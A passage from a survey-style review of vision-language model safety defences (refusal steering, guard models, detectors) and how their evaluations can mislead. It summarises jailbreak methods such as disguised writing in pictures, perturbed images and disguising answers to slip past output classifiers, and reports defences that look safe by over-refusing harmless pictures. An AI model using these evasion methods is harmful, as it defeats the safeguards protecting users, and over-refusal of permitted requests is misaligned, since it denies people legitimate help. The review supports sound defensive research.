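Here v is a direction, such as the refusal direction, and α sets how strongly the activations are pushed along it. In the earlier two-number example, the model refused whenever the first coordinate was above 3. A picture had moved a harmful request from (5, 1) to (2, 5), so the model answered. Let v be (1, 0), and suppose a question about sharpening kitchen knives has a first coordinate of 1.5 and one about a holiday photo has 0. The table shows the first coordinate after steering.

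| α | Harmful request with picture | Kitchen knives | Holiday photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0, answers | 1.5, answers | 0.0, answers |
| 1.2 | 3.2, refuses | 2.7, answers | 1.2, answers |
| 2 | 4.0, refuses | 3.5, refuses | 2.0, answers |
| 4 | 6.0, refuses | 5.5, refuses | 4.0, refuses |

Only values of α between 1 and 1.5 give the right result for all three. In a real model, harmful and harmless requests overlap, so there may be no value that works for all of them. A strong push can also damage the answers the model still gives.

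D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, steered recent VLMs with refusal directions computed only from text. The directions worked on pictures, but they also made the models refuse harmless ones. Steering at one layer of Gemma 3 4B made it refuse 96.4% of harmless pictures. In that model, activations for both harmful and harmless pictures pointed strongly towards refusal. Studies of LLaVA had found nearly the reverse, that pictures moved activations away from refusal, so a correction that suits one model could be wrong for another.

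Their solution, MARS, first measures the average activation m for pictures of random colours, which have no meaning. It then steers only if the input lies further towards refusal than that average:

h' = h + α max(0, (h − m) · v) v

Suppose m has a first coordinate of 1.5. The harmful request's first coordinate is 2, which exceeds m's by 0.5, so with α = 3 it rises to 3.5 and the model refuses. The other two questions don't exceed m, so their activations don't change. MARS also chooses the layer automatically and sets α separately for each input, to avoid pushing activations far from those of ordinary text.

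The next table shows results without and with MARS. The first two columns give the share of pictures that each model refused to caption. The third gives the share of replies to HADES that Llama Guard judged unsafe, and the last gives accuracy on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with pictures.

| Model | Unsafe pictures refused | Safe pictures refused | Unsafe replies to HADES | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
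| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% → 43.3% | 0.1% → 1.3% | 62.6% → 17.9% | 39.8% → 39.8% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.1% → 7.3% | 59.0% → 2.4% | 50.1% → 50.1% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% | 37.4% → 20.2% | 51.3% → 51.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% | 8.0% → 0.4% | 50.8% → 50.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.1% → 0.6% | 8.8% → 0.2% | 50.8% → 38.2% |

These gains are large for a method that needs no further training and no harmful pictures. Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe pictures when the average for coloured pictures was not subtracted. ECSO, the defence that replaces pictures with captions, raised refusals of unsafe pictures by less than five points on four of the five models.

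For unsafe video clips paired with harmless-looking questions, the method also raised the refusal rate from 28.8% to 88.2% on Qwen3-VL and from 26.2% to 78.2% on Qwen3.5, but only from 4.7% to 11.9% on InternVL3.5.

D'Incà and colleagues say MARS preserves usefulness, and it did in four of the models. But Qwen3.5 lost 12.6 points on MMMU and 11.1 on a harder version of the test, a large loss in exchange for removing the 8.8% of HADES replies that were unsafe. They attribute the loss to modest over-refusal, yet Qwen3.5 refused fewer safe pictures than any other steered model. A developer who checked only whether it still captioned harmless photos would have concluded that steering barely affected its usefulness.

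## Detectors and guard models

A detector leaves the model unchanged and flags exchanges that look harmful, so the surrounding system can block the answer or end the conversation. It can examine the input, the model's activations, or the output.

Many products combine these. LlavaGuard judges pictures, so it mainly serves as an input detector, though it could also check a generated image. Its developers trained it on 5,500 human-labelled examples covering nine kinds of risk, according to *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026). Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter guard model from Meta, can check both requests and replies. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) lists LlavaGuard and Llama Guard 4 among the guards that receive the picture and the text. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used one classifier for inputs and another for outputs, and a later version also reads activations.

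### Screening the answer

When a model answers in text, an output detector scores the same answer the same way, however the request arrived. It also has no image encoder for an attacker to perturb. The small guard that Azulay and colleagues tried on their visual cipher had these advantages.

The advantage disappears when the answer does not look harmful by itself, as with a false report of a healthy liver. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes another example, in which attackers got past the 2025 classifiers by having the model disguise its answer, for instance by using innocent names for chemicals. Disguises can make the model less capable. Two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The gap between the two results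 worries Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

An exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request while the model is still writing, replaced the separate classifiers. Hired attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. At the old rate, they would have found about four in 226,000 queries, so this difference alone is weak evidence that the new design is safer.

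An exchange classifier also depends more on the input's modality than an output detector does. If the information needed to decode a disguised answer is in an image, the classifier has to interpret the image and may misread it.

When the answer is a picture or a sound, the detector has to interpret pixels or a waveform, which brings all the difficulties that VLMs have. The image checkers that missed violations in DALL·E 3's pictures had this problem. A transcript of a spoken answer would capture the words but not other features, such as an imitation of someone's voice. Many guards also receive only part of the material. In *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), which concerns systems that generate video with sound, two of the guards accepted only text, and three others accepted text and still images but were given only the text when a task included video.

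### When attacks are rare

Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless requests, and one request in 10,000 is an attack. A million requests then include 100 attacks, of which it catches 99, and 999,900 harmless requests, of which it flags 9,999. The share of its alarms that are right is

99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.01

If the system blocked every request that raised an alarm, it would turn away about 100 legitimate requests for each attack it stopped. Detecting every attack would barely change this ratio, but cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would mean that about half the alarms were real attacks.

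In a trial on real traffic, the final system of the 2026 Constitutional Classifiers flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or 500 per million, compared with 0.38%, or 3,800 per million, for the 2025 version. The lower rate matters because, when attacks are rare, false alarms can greatly outnumber correct flags. If 100 exchanges in a million were attacks and each system caught them all, 20% of the new system's flags would be correct, compared with 2.6% of the old one's. The true share of attacks may be different.

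The system saves computation by checking in two stages. A cheap detector screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one, so a false alarm at the first stage costs some computing time but does not block anyone. In an earlier version, about 10% of traffic went to the second stage. The final version's first stage is a linear probe, which reads activations that the model has already computed:

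p = σ(w · a + b)

Here, a is the activation vector, w and b are learned numbers, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. During training, Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens before this conversion, so that one odd token cannot cause a whole exchange to be classified as harmful. The second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier.

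The whole system needs less than a fortieth of the computation of the original exchange classifier. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to all eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI also added activation classifiers to GPT-5.6's safeguards to detect cyber abuse.

### Detecting attacks that are new to the detector

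A detector trained on known attacks may miss new ones. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, avoid this by training without any jailbreaks. Their detector, LoD, works in four steps:

1. At each layer, a linear classifier estimates from the activations how likely the input is to be unsafe. Its training data are 100 harmless requests and 100 plainly harmful ones, all with matching pictures.
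2. LoD keeps the layers whose classifiers are at least 90% accurate on other examples, and puts their estimates into a list S.
3. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, produces a reconstruction Ŝ. It has trained on only 320 harmless inputs, so it should rebuild unfamiliar patterns badly.
4. LoD flags the input if the error ‖Ŝ − S‖² is above a threshold.

Suppose three layers usually give values of about (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) for harmless inputs, and an attack gives (0.2, 0.7, 0.5). If the autoencoder reconstructs the attack's values as (0.1, 0.2, 0.1), the squared error is 0.01 + 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.42. When it reconstructs a harmless input's values almost exactly, the error is near zero.

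Liang and colleagues tried six attacks on three VLMs and measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input (0.5 is guessing). It averaged 0.98 on LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL, and 0.97 on CogVLM. The layer classifiers typically scored attacked inputs as less unsafe than plainly harmful requests but more unsafe than harmless ones. This fits Wei and colleagues' account that a model can detect that a request is harmful and still answer it.

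A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly when false alarms must be rare. The table shows the share of attacks LoD caught at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless inputs.

| Attack | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowcharts (FC-Attack) | 47.7% | 99.9% | 70.5% |
| Unfamiliar forms of input (JOOD) | 44.3% | 81.5% | 76.7% |
| HADES | 98.0% | 98.3% | 99.8% |
| Disguised writing in a picture (MML) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
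| Perturbed image (Qi and colleagues) | 79.7% | 99.5% | 93.8% |
| Perturbed image with optimised text (UMK) | 22.3% | 79.0% | 89.5% |
| Average | 48.7% | 76.4% | 71.7% |

LoD caught none of the MML attacks, even though its AUROC against them on LLaVA-1.6 was 0.96. This can happen if the attacks score higher than 96 of every 100 harmless inputs but lower than the other four. The detector would then have to flag those four to catch any of the attacks.

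An older detector, GradSafe, caught every MML attack on CogVLM at the same false-alarm rate, but no more than 5% of any other type of attack, so combining the two detectors might work better than using either alone. The threshold that Liang and colleagues suggest for practical use flags about 10% of harmless inputs. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, only about one in 1,000 flagged requests would be an attack.

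The LoD paper acknowledges that the detector depends on the model it monitors and may need adapting to new designs. Refitting is quick, since training took 14 seconds, but LoD needs access to the model's activations. The paper's tests leave out attacks that deliberately manipulate those activations.

*SelfGuard* (Jing, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by examining only the input, using CLIP's embeddings. It is trained on harmless pairs of pictures and questions (239 in one test) and on altered copies of them. The alterations mismatch the picture and question, insert a harmful concept, or wrap the question in a manipulative format. SelfGuard learns a score for each kind of alteration and adds the three scores using learned weights.

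SelfGuard's training uses no real attacks, but it relies on a list of harmful concepts. When Jing and colleagues cut the list from 13 categories to one, the AUROC of the concept score alone fell from 0.91 to 0.74. SelfGuard could therefore have trouble detecting new kinds of harm, even if it can detect known kinds in new disguises.

The full detector reached an AUROC of 0.98 on both MM-SafetyBench and FigStep. On SIUO, which pairs harmless text with harmless pictures that are harmful in combination, it scored 0.85, a good result for such a small system. Three other detectors scored between 0.40 and 0.66 on SIUO.

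False alarms are the main weakness. SelfGuard caught 99.1% of attacks but flagged 20.2% of harmless requests that were unusually long, complex or formulaic. The other detectors in that test flagged 27% to 40% of those requests. SelfGuard also flagged 18.3% of harmless questions that contained words related to danger. If all harmless traffic looked like the unusual requests and one request in 10,000 were an attack, only about one alarm in 2,000 would be correct. That proportion should be higher on ordinary traffic.

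Jing and colleagues warn that their artificial alterations may not represent real attacks, and they have not tested SelfGuard against fully adaptive attacks. SelfGuard also judges each input separately, so it could miss a request spread over a conversation.

### Guards for every modality

*Omni-UBench* offers the broadest comparison of guards that accept text, pictures, sound and video. Its 183,977 samples come from 37 sources, and more than half are jailbreaks. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested 15 candidates, seven of them general models that they simply asked to judge each input and eight of them dedicated guards. They scored each on safety (catching harm), utility (passing ordinary requests) and reliability (judging on real evidence), then combined the scores:

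balanced score = (safety × utility × reliability)^(1/3)

The balanced score penalises a guard that does badly on any one of safety, utility or reliability. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B scored 80.3 on safety by flagging almost everything, but only 34.5 on utility and about 12 on reliability. Its balanced score was 32.3, whereas a simple average would have been about 42.

MiMo-V2.5, a general model with 311 billion parameters, scored highest at 91.9. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 87.6, and the best dedicated guard, OmniGuard-7B, scored 86.0. A model therefore does not need special training as a guard to score well, but checking every request with a model as large as MiMo-V2.5 would be expensive.

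The next table shows how often five of the candidates flagged each type of input. A higher rate is better in the first four columns but worse in the last, where the inputs pair a harmless picture with harmless wording borrowed from jailbreaks.

| Guard | FigStep | Disguised writing (MML) | Harmful only together (SIUO) | Harmful video alone | Harmless picture, borrowed wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
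| MiMo-V2.5 | 90% | 95% | 58% | 65% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 93% | 71% | 31% | 37% |
| OmniGuard-7B | 77% | 9% | 8% | 26% | 3% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 95% | 67% | 73% | 8% | 74% |
| MultiGuard | 100% | 100% | 51% | 98% | 84% |

MultiGuard seems the strongest except in the last column. It also raised an alarm in 79% of cases where the researchers had replaced the picture with a blank one, so many of its correct alarms probably depended little on the picture. The borrowed wording is a realistic test because someone who photographs a cake being iced and asks for the steps shown would use much the same words as some of these attacks.

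Averaged over all the candidates, guards caught 39% of the SIUO cases, which require interpreting a picture and a sentence together. They caught 42% of harmful videos presented alone, compared with 86% to 90% for text, pictures or sound alone. When text and sound accompanied the video, the figure rose to 93%, perhaps because the guards could rely on the words.

Training on safety data improved Qwen3-Omni-30B's jailbreak score by 21.2 points but lowered its reliability by 12.4. MiniCPM-o-4.5 gained 47.5 points on jailbreaks and lost 30.7 in reliability. Some of the higher catch rate may therefore come from flagging familiar wording.

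A guard also has to follow the rules of the product it protects. *SingGuard* (2026) cites evidence that image guards trained on one fixed policy do worse when the rules change. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* describes a separate problem, an attack that makes guards flag harmless inputs, which could block legitimate users.

### What developers publish about image and audio attacks

Developers' system cards report some results for harmful pictures and speech, but testing ordinary harmful requests is different from testing attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers disallowed requests that combine text and images, and reports that Astra generally responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its separate jailbreak tests used both fixed prompts from attacker models and attackers that adapted over several turns, but the card doesn't mention pictures or sound when describing them. OpenAI ran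 these jailbreak tests without its production classifiers, so they measure the model's own resistance rather than the detectors' performance.

For voice, OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes checks on input and output during the conversation. The system can interrupt an answer, play a safety message or end the call. OpenAI tested the models with difficult examples from users' recordings and with synthetic speech designed to probe its policies. The new models generally matched or outperformed their predecessors. Red-teamers also tried "audio-specific perturbations" with the system-level safeguards switched off, but the card gives no success rates for these attacks, with or without the safeguards.

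Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1's safeguards block potentially risky exchanges. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card lists jailbreak resistance as something the company is still improving. Neither statement distinguishes between modalities.

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026), an outside evaluation, tested seven models on text, pictures with text, or image generation. GPT-5.2 did best on the tests with pictures, with 92.14% of its responses judged safe. That figure comes from a set of benchmarks, so it does not show how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

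## Why defences are hard to validate

Papers on defences usually report how far an attack success rate fell. SafeMLLM, for example, cut the average for one perturbed-image attack from 64.0% to 1.5%. A drop like this shows that a defence works only if six other things are true:

1. The attacks were strong enough to expose the defence's weaknesses.
2. Later attacks will resemble the ones in the test.
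3. The judge could tell successful attacks from failed ones.
4. A real attacker gets no more tries than the test allowed.
5. The benchmark required the model to understand the picture or recording.
6. The defended model is still useful.

### Attackers who know about the defence

A defence can look strong because the attacker didn't take it into account. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. Researchers learned how much adaptive attacks matter from image classifiers, where success is simple to define: a small perturbation makes the model give a wrong label.

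Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference, all claimed to be robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients. The classifier was still sensitive to small perturbations, but the defence kept the attacker from computing a useful gradient to find them. Some defences had a step with no gradient, some added randomness, and some used a computation so long that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or grew out of control. Athalye and colleagues approximated the missing gradients, averaged over the randomness or rewrote the long computation. They circumvented six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. Adversarial training held up better, with 47% accuracy under attack on a standard set of small photos.

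They also listed five signs that a test has missed the worst perturbations:

- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- Random search finds perturbations that the gradient search missed.
- Allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate.
- The success rate stays below 100% even with no limit on the change.

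The results for Q-MLLM, which rounds image embeddings to entries in a fixed list, show the last two signs. One perturbed-image attack on it failed every time, with or without a limit on how much the image could change. But these signs are weaker evidence for a jailbreak than for a classifier. With no limit, an attacker can always fool a classifier by replacing a photo of a dog with one of a cat, but there may be no image that makes a given model comply with a harmful request. An attack that took the rounding step into account would help show whether Q-MLLM is robust or whether images that break it exist but are hard to find.

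Some researchers began to count a defence as robust if it showed none of the five signs on the gradient obfuscation checklist. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that the signs do not cover every case. They focus on defences that add random noise inside the network.

Almost no defence papers included an adaptive test in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020, according to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They nevertheless circumvented all 13 recent defences they examined, using only well-known techniques. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Others had optimised a quantity that did not track the attack's success, so even a perfect search could have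 failed. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers, and often only one or two parts of a complicated defence mattered. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own attack.

Defences for language models have also failed against stronger attacks than those first used to test them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection in text. They used gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and a competition with more than 500 human participants, choosing the attack that seemed most promising for each defence. The original evaluations of most of the defences had found attack success rates near zero. The new attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the defences, and the team checked the successes by hand.

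One of the 12 defences was circuit breakers, which had cut the average attack success rate on Mistral-7B to 9.8% in its developers' tests. Nasr and colleagues reached 100% on HarmBench. Against a defence that trains models to resist prompt injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% on a fixed set of attacks to 96% in their tests. The most resistant of four detectors still let through 71% of attacks. The team also compared automated search with human attackers on a selection of cases. The search succeeded 69% of the time, and the human participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time.

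None of these tests used images or audio, so they do not measure how often multimodal defences fail. But there is little reason to expect multimodal defences to do better, because an attacker who can send an image can still use every text attack and also has an input that is easier to search with gradients.

Fixed tests remain common all the same. Jing and colleagues, for example, scored SelfGuard on three existing benchmarks, MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and JailBreakV-28K.

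### Attacks that nobody has tried yet

Even a strong set of attacks includes only methods people have already thought of. The large, careful experiments of 2024 correctly showed that jailbreak images made with the known methods did not transfer, but within two years other methods had succeeded on some models.

Athalye and colleagues note that a defender has to rule out every possible attack, while an attacker needs only one that works. For image classifiers, researchers made this manageable by agreeing on a limit to how much an attack can change each pixel value, such as 8/255. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that jailbreaks have no such natural limit, because a model should not give out dangerous instructions whatever the input looks like. It is also unclear what should count as an attack, since someone who types harmful text and asks the model to repeat it gets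 a harmful output but learns nothing new.

Defences trained on examples of attacks are especially vulnerable. In most of machine learning, a system that handles only familiar cases well is still useful, but an attacker will look for the unfamiliar ones. Nasr and colleagues found that the defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break.

Attackers may also automate the search for new methods. In *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker*, Cui, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker that improves its own strategy, and they report that it stayed effective on unseen VLMs and against representative defences. Certificates cover new attacks only for inputs within the certified distance.

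### Judges that disagree

*JailbreakEval* (2024) reviewed nearly 90 papers on jailbreaks and compared 20 automated judges, whose verdicts differed significantly. A majority vote of the best five did slightly worse than the single best judge.

*The VLLM Safety Paradox* (Guo, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) compared two popular kinds of judge. One looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts any reply without them as a successful attack. The other is a guard model, Llama Guard. Cohen's kappa for the two was mostly negative or close to 0, which means they agreed about as often as chance would predict.

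When successes are rare, kappa can be this low even if two judges usually agree. Suppose each judge flags five of 100 replies, but never the same ones. They agree on the other 90, and both report an attack success rate of 5%. Kappa is then about −0.05, because two judges who each flagged five replies at random would agree slightly more often on average. Matching success rates therefore don't show that judges agree on which attacks succeeded.

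Guo and colleagues showed that a useless defence can easily score well on a jailbreak benchmark. They told models to answer each question and then add "I'm sorry". This instruction did not ask the models to withhold anything, but it produced good results with InternVL2, which follows instructions well.

A model-based judge can make a defence look more effective than it is when both use the same classifier. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful replies and the judge recognises 80 of them. An output filter built on the same classifier blocks those 80 and passes the other 20, which the judge then grades as harmless. The reported attack success rate is 0%, but 20 harmful replies have reached the user. Rando and colleagues warn about this overlap between filters and judges.

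Judges can also overcount successful attacks. A judge that counts every reply except a refusal as a success will include replies that are wrong or off the subject. An attacker who optimises against an automated judge may find harmless replies that it scores as successes.

Even careful judges find confused answers hard to grade. The judges used by Azulay and colleagues had 624 disagreements, 221 of them over whether the model had misunderstood the request or complied with it. Ties were settled with the lowest grade, which guards against overstating an attack's success but would overstate a defence's, since some of the doubtful replies may be useful to an attacker.

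Even when a judge grades confusion correctly, the success rate hides it, because a confused model and one that refuses both score as safe.

### One try or many

The visual cipher succeeded on 15.1% of requests to Claude Haiku 4.5 when Azulay and colleagues allowed one try for each. If five tries were independent and each had a 15.1% chance, the share of requests with at least one success would be

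1 − (1 − 0.151)^5 ≈ 0.559

The measured share was 40.9%. The formula overestimates it because it treats every request as equally hard. Some requests fail nearly every time, and changing the cipher's symbols helps little. Others succeed often, so extra tries repeat a success the attacker already has.

An invented example comes close to the measured result. Suppose half the requests never succeed and the other half succeed 30.2% of the time. The average for one try is still 15.1%, but over five tries it is

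½ × [1 − (1 − 0.302)^5] ≈ 0.417

Any such variation between requests makes the true figure lower than the simple formula predicts. The success rates by subject suggest that requests varied a good deal. Over five tries, the cipher worked on 72.7% of cybercrime requests and 25.0% of harassment requests.

Nobody can calculate a five-try success rate from a one-try rate, or the reverse, without measuring both. The number of tries also affects comparisons. With one try, FigStep succeeded on 10.1% of requests to Gemini 3 Flash and 4.0% to Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the Pro model looks more than twice as resistant. With five tries, the rate was 10.1% for both. The alignment gap for the cipher on Claude Haiku 4.5 grew from about 11 points with one try to 30 with five.

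How well a defence withstands repeated attempts depends on whether the remaining successes are spread over all requests or concentrated on a few. If attacks succeed 60% of the time on every request, a defence that blocks two-thirds of otherwise successful attacks at random cuts that rate to 20%, but an attacker who can try 20 times will still succeed on 99% of requests. A defence that instead blocks every attack on two-thirds of the requests also cuts the average single-try success rate to 20%, but repeated tries will never succeed on those requests.

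### Benchmarks that give the answer away in the text

A test of multimodal safety should include requests that are harmful only when the model combines the picture with the text. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *VLSBench* that four existing benchmarks mostly lacked such requests. They had a guard model judge each pair of picture and text, then the text alone. On VLSafe, the guard labelled 91.35% of the pairs unsafe, and for 91.08% of all pairs it labelled both the pair and the text alone unsafe. The difference was less than one percentage point on all four benchmarks. A model could therefore ignore the picture and still refuse nearly all the pairs that the guard labelled unsafe.

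This check may underestimate the share of requests that depend on the picture. If the guard failed to detect that a picture and a sentence were harmful together, it would label the pair safe, and the pair would drop out of the comparison. On one of the four benchmarks, the guard labelled only 30.91% of the pairs unsafe.

Hu and colleagues built VLSBench, a benchmark of 2,241 image-text pairs whose text is harmless by itself. They used a language model to rewrite harmful questions until they no longer mentioned what was in the picture, and people checked the final pairs. In one example, a picture of drugs and syringes comes with a question about getting fast results with "this equipment".

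The next table compares ways of training two VLMs. SafeBench is the set of questions used in FigStep, and MM-Vet is a general test of visual ability. FigStep keeps the typed text neutral, so the criticism of SafeBench applies to tests that also type out the question.

| Model and extra training | Safe on SafeBench | Safe on VLSBench | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, none | 50.6% | 6.6% | 29.8 |
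| Fine-tuning on text | 96.4% | 14.0% | 30.6 |
| Fine-tuning with pictures | 99.2% | 21.3% | 25.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with pictures | 96.4% | 35.5% | 17.9 |
| Unlearning on text | 99.8% | – | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, none | 87.2% | 13.8% | 53.8 |
| Fine-tuning on text | 98.8% | 67.4% | 46.5 |
| Fine-tuning with pictures | 100% | 78.4% | 30.3 |

Every safety-trained version of LLaVA looked almost perfectly safe on SafeBench. On VLSBench, training with pictures helped more than training on text alone, but even the best version was safe only about a third of the time. Hu and colleagues conclude that text-only training suits the older benchmarks, but that models need pictures in their safety training to handle requests like those in VLSBench.

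The results for Qwen2-VL complicate this conclusion. Text-only training raised its score by 54 points, compared with 65 for training with pictures. A model with better vision may be able to apply refusals learned from text to what it sees. But Qwen2-VL may also have become more cautious about everything, which VLSBench can't detect because it contains no harmless pairs. VLSBench counts a reply as safe if it refuses or if it answers with a suitable warning, and most of Qwen2-VL's safe replies were answers with warnings. Adding a safety instruction to the prompt raised LLaVA's score to 44.5% on a sample of 500 pairs, higher than any of the training methods achieved on the full set.

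These models date from 2024, when GPT-4o scored 21.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 49.8%. Such requests are still difficult. In *Omni-UBench*, from 2026, the guards caught an average of only 39% of cases in which the text and picture were harmless separately but harmful together.

### Models that are safe because they are less useful

The last column of the table shows that some of the safety training lowered MM-Vet scores. Fine-tuning with pictures gave Qwen2-VL its best safety scores but cut its MM-Vet score from 53.8 to 30.3. Fine-tuning on text lowered that score much less. For LLaVA, the method with the best VLSBench score had the lowest MM-Vet score apart from unlearning.

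The unlearned model scored 99.8% on SafeBench and 0 on MM-Vet because it repeated itself instead of answering. Chakraborty and colleagues, who introduced the method, had found almost no loss on questions about ordinary pictures. The two teams may have used different training settings, and another version of unlearning in the same study kept most of the model's abilities. But a paper that reported only safety scores would have ranked the broken model among the best.

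Over-refusal needs its own test. Guo and colleagues ran one on models defended either by fine-tuning on VLGuard or by a protective instruction called AdaShield. They asked the models to describe harmless pictures and to answer questions from MM-SafetyBench with the harmful content removed. The models often refused both. Some of the rewritten questions made little sense without their original pictures, so refusing them was not always a mistake, but refusing to describe a harmless picture was. Guo and colleagues attribute much of the two defences' near-perfect performance on jailbreak benchmarks to this excessive caution.

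### OmniSafeBench-MM, an attempt at a common test

Two defences are hard to compare if their developers tested them with different attacks, requests and judges. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) combines 13 attacks and 15 defences in one open toolbox to provide a common test. Its requests cover nine areas of risk in 50 subcategories and are phrased as questions, commands or statements.

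The scoring is stricter than a simple yes or no. Each reply gets three grades: H for how much harm it could help to cause (1 to 10), A for how well it does what the user asked (1 to 5), and D for how detailed it is (1 to 5). An attack succeeds only if

H ≥ 3, A ≥ 3 and D ≥ 3

A vague answer to a dangerous question counts as a failed attack. This is partly why four of five white-box attacks on MiniGPT-4 succeeded less than half the time. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a reply may lack detail because of safety training or because the model cannot give more. The score fairly measures the danger from that model today, but it does not separate these two causes.

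Some very low attack success rates on weak models probably reflect a failure to understand the attack rather than resistance to it. FigStep succeeded against DeepSeek-VL2 44.5% of the time, but MML, which requires the model to decode disguised writing, succeeded only 0.3% of the time. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, MML succeeded more often than FigStep, at 50.7% compared with 15.8%. Both attacks succeeded less often on GPT-5, at 4.2% for FigStep and 15.3% for MML. Both commercial models have since been succeeded by newer ones.

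The most informative results on the defences come from tests on GPT-4o. The table shows attack success rates for five of the 13 defences tested. The CS-DJ attack fills the picture with distracting material, and the HIMRD attack splits the harmful request between the picture and the text.

| Defence on GPT-4o | CS-DJ | FigStep | MML | HIMRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0% | 9.7% | 56.6% | 12.9% |
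| JailGuard | 3.1% | 9.1% | 56.1% | 10.1% |
| AdaShield | 9.1% | 1.3% | 37.9% | 1.4% |
| ECSO | 13.2% | 8.3% | 27.5% | 5.7% |
| QGuard | 18.7% | 2.6% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| MLLM-Protector | 14.9% | 4.6% | 0.3% | 3.7% |

JailGuard was the best defence tested against CS-DJ but did almost nothing against MML. QGuard stopped almost all MML attacks but few CS-DJ attacks. A developer who had tested only one of these attacks could have chosen a defence that was nearly useless against the other.

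The toolbox makes comparisons fairer but does not solve the earlier problems. Its defence results come from four existing attacks, none adapted to the defences. Jia and colleagues say that some defences made models less helpful but report no results on harmless requests, so QGuard's low rates could come partly from over-refusal. The defences that change the model's training or output probabilities were tested only on LLaVA-1.5, which resisted CS-DJ completely and MML almost completely without any defence.

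The paper also gives the number of models as 18 in one place and 16 in another, and its figure for MML on LLaVA after VLGuard training is 1.13% in a table but 1.73% in the text. Open code should let others find out which figures are right.

### What outsiders cannot see

White-box tests are possible only with open models. A commercial service may add several processing steps before and after the model, and Rando and colleagues note that the provider may update any of these steps without notice.

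A perturbed photo can fail to jailbreak a chatbot for several reasons. The model may recognise the harmful request and refuse it. The service may compress or shrink the photo and destroy the perturbation. An input filter may stop the request, or an output filter may replace a harmful answer with a standard refusal. The user sees much the same reply each time, so they can't tell from it what stopped the attack. If the provider later changed how it resizes photos, the attack might start to work even with the same model.

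Hidden safeguards also make it difficult to test a new defence on a commercial model. In the GPT-4o results above, every defence ran on top of whatever safeguards OpenAI already had, so the rates apply to the combination. The same defence could perform very differently on another model. If the provider updated the service between the tests with and without the defence, the update could account for part of the difference in rates.

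Secrecy makes attacks harder to design, and Rando and colleagues accept that layered and partly secret safeguards have protected users. But they worry that secrecy also prevents independent researchers from repeating a test or designing a proper adaptive attack, so weaknesses may go unnoticed until someone exploits them. They also say that newer models may well be harder to attack by typical methods, but that most models still produce harmful output under a strong enough attack.

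### What a convincing test would contain

The right test for a defence depends on the purpose of the test. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) distinguishes between protecting a real system from an attacker and using robustness to measure progress in machine learning. The first requires details of the attacker and the harm. Rando and colleagues recommend that papers state whether their aim is scientific progress or security. For scientific progress, they favour narrow problems with exact definitions, such as perturbations below a fixed size. For security, showing that a serious attack works can be valuable even if nobody can define "harmful" precisely.

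For a defence meant to protect a real VLM, a convincing test would need most of the following:

- The developers state what the attacker knows and can change, including whether they can send several pictures or continue a conversation.
- People who did not build the defence attack it with full knowledge of how it works and enough time and computing power to adapt. Nasr and colleagues recommend that developers also try to break their own defence by hand and make it easy for others to do so.
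- Every request appears as text, as a picture and divided between the two, with blank and unrelated pictures as controls.
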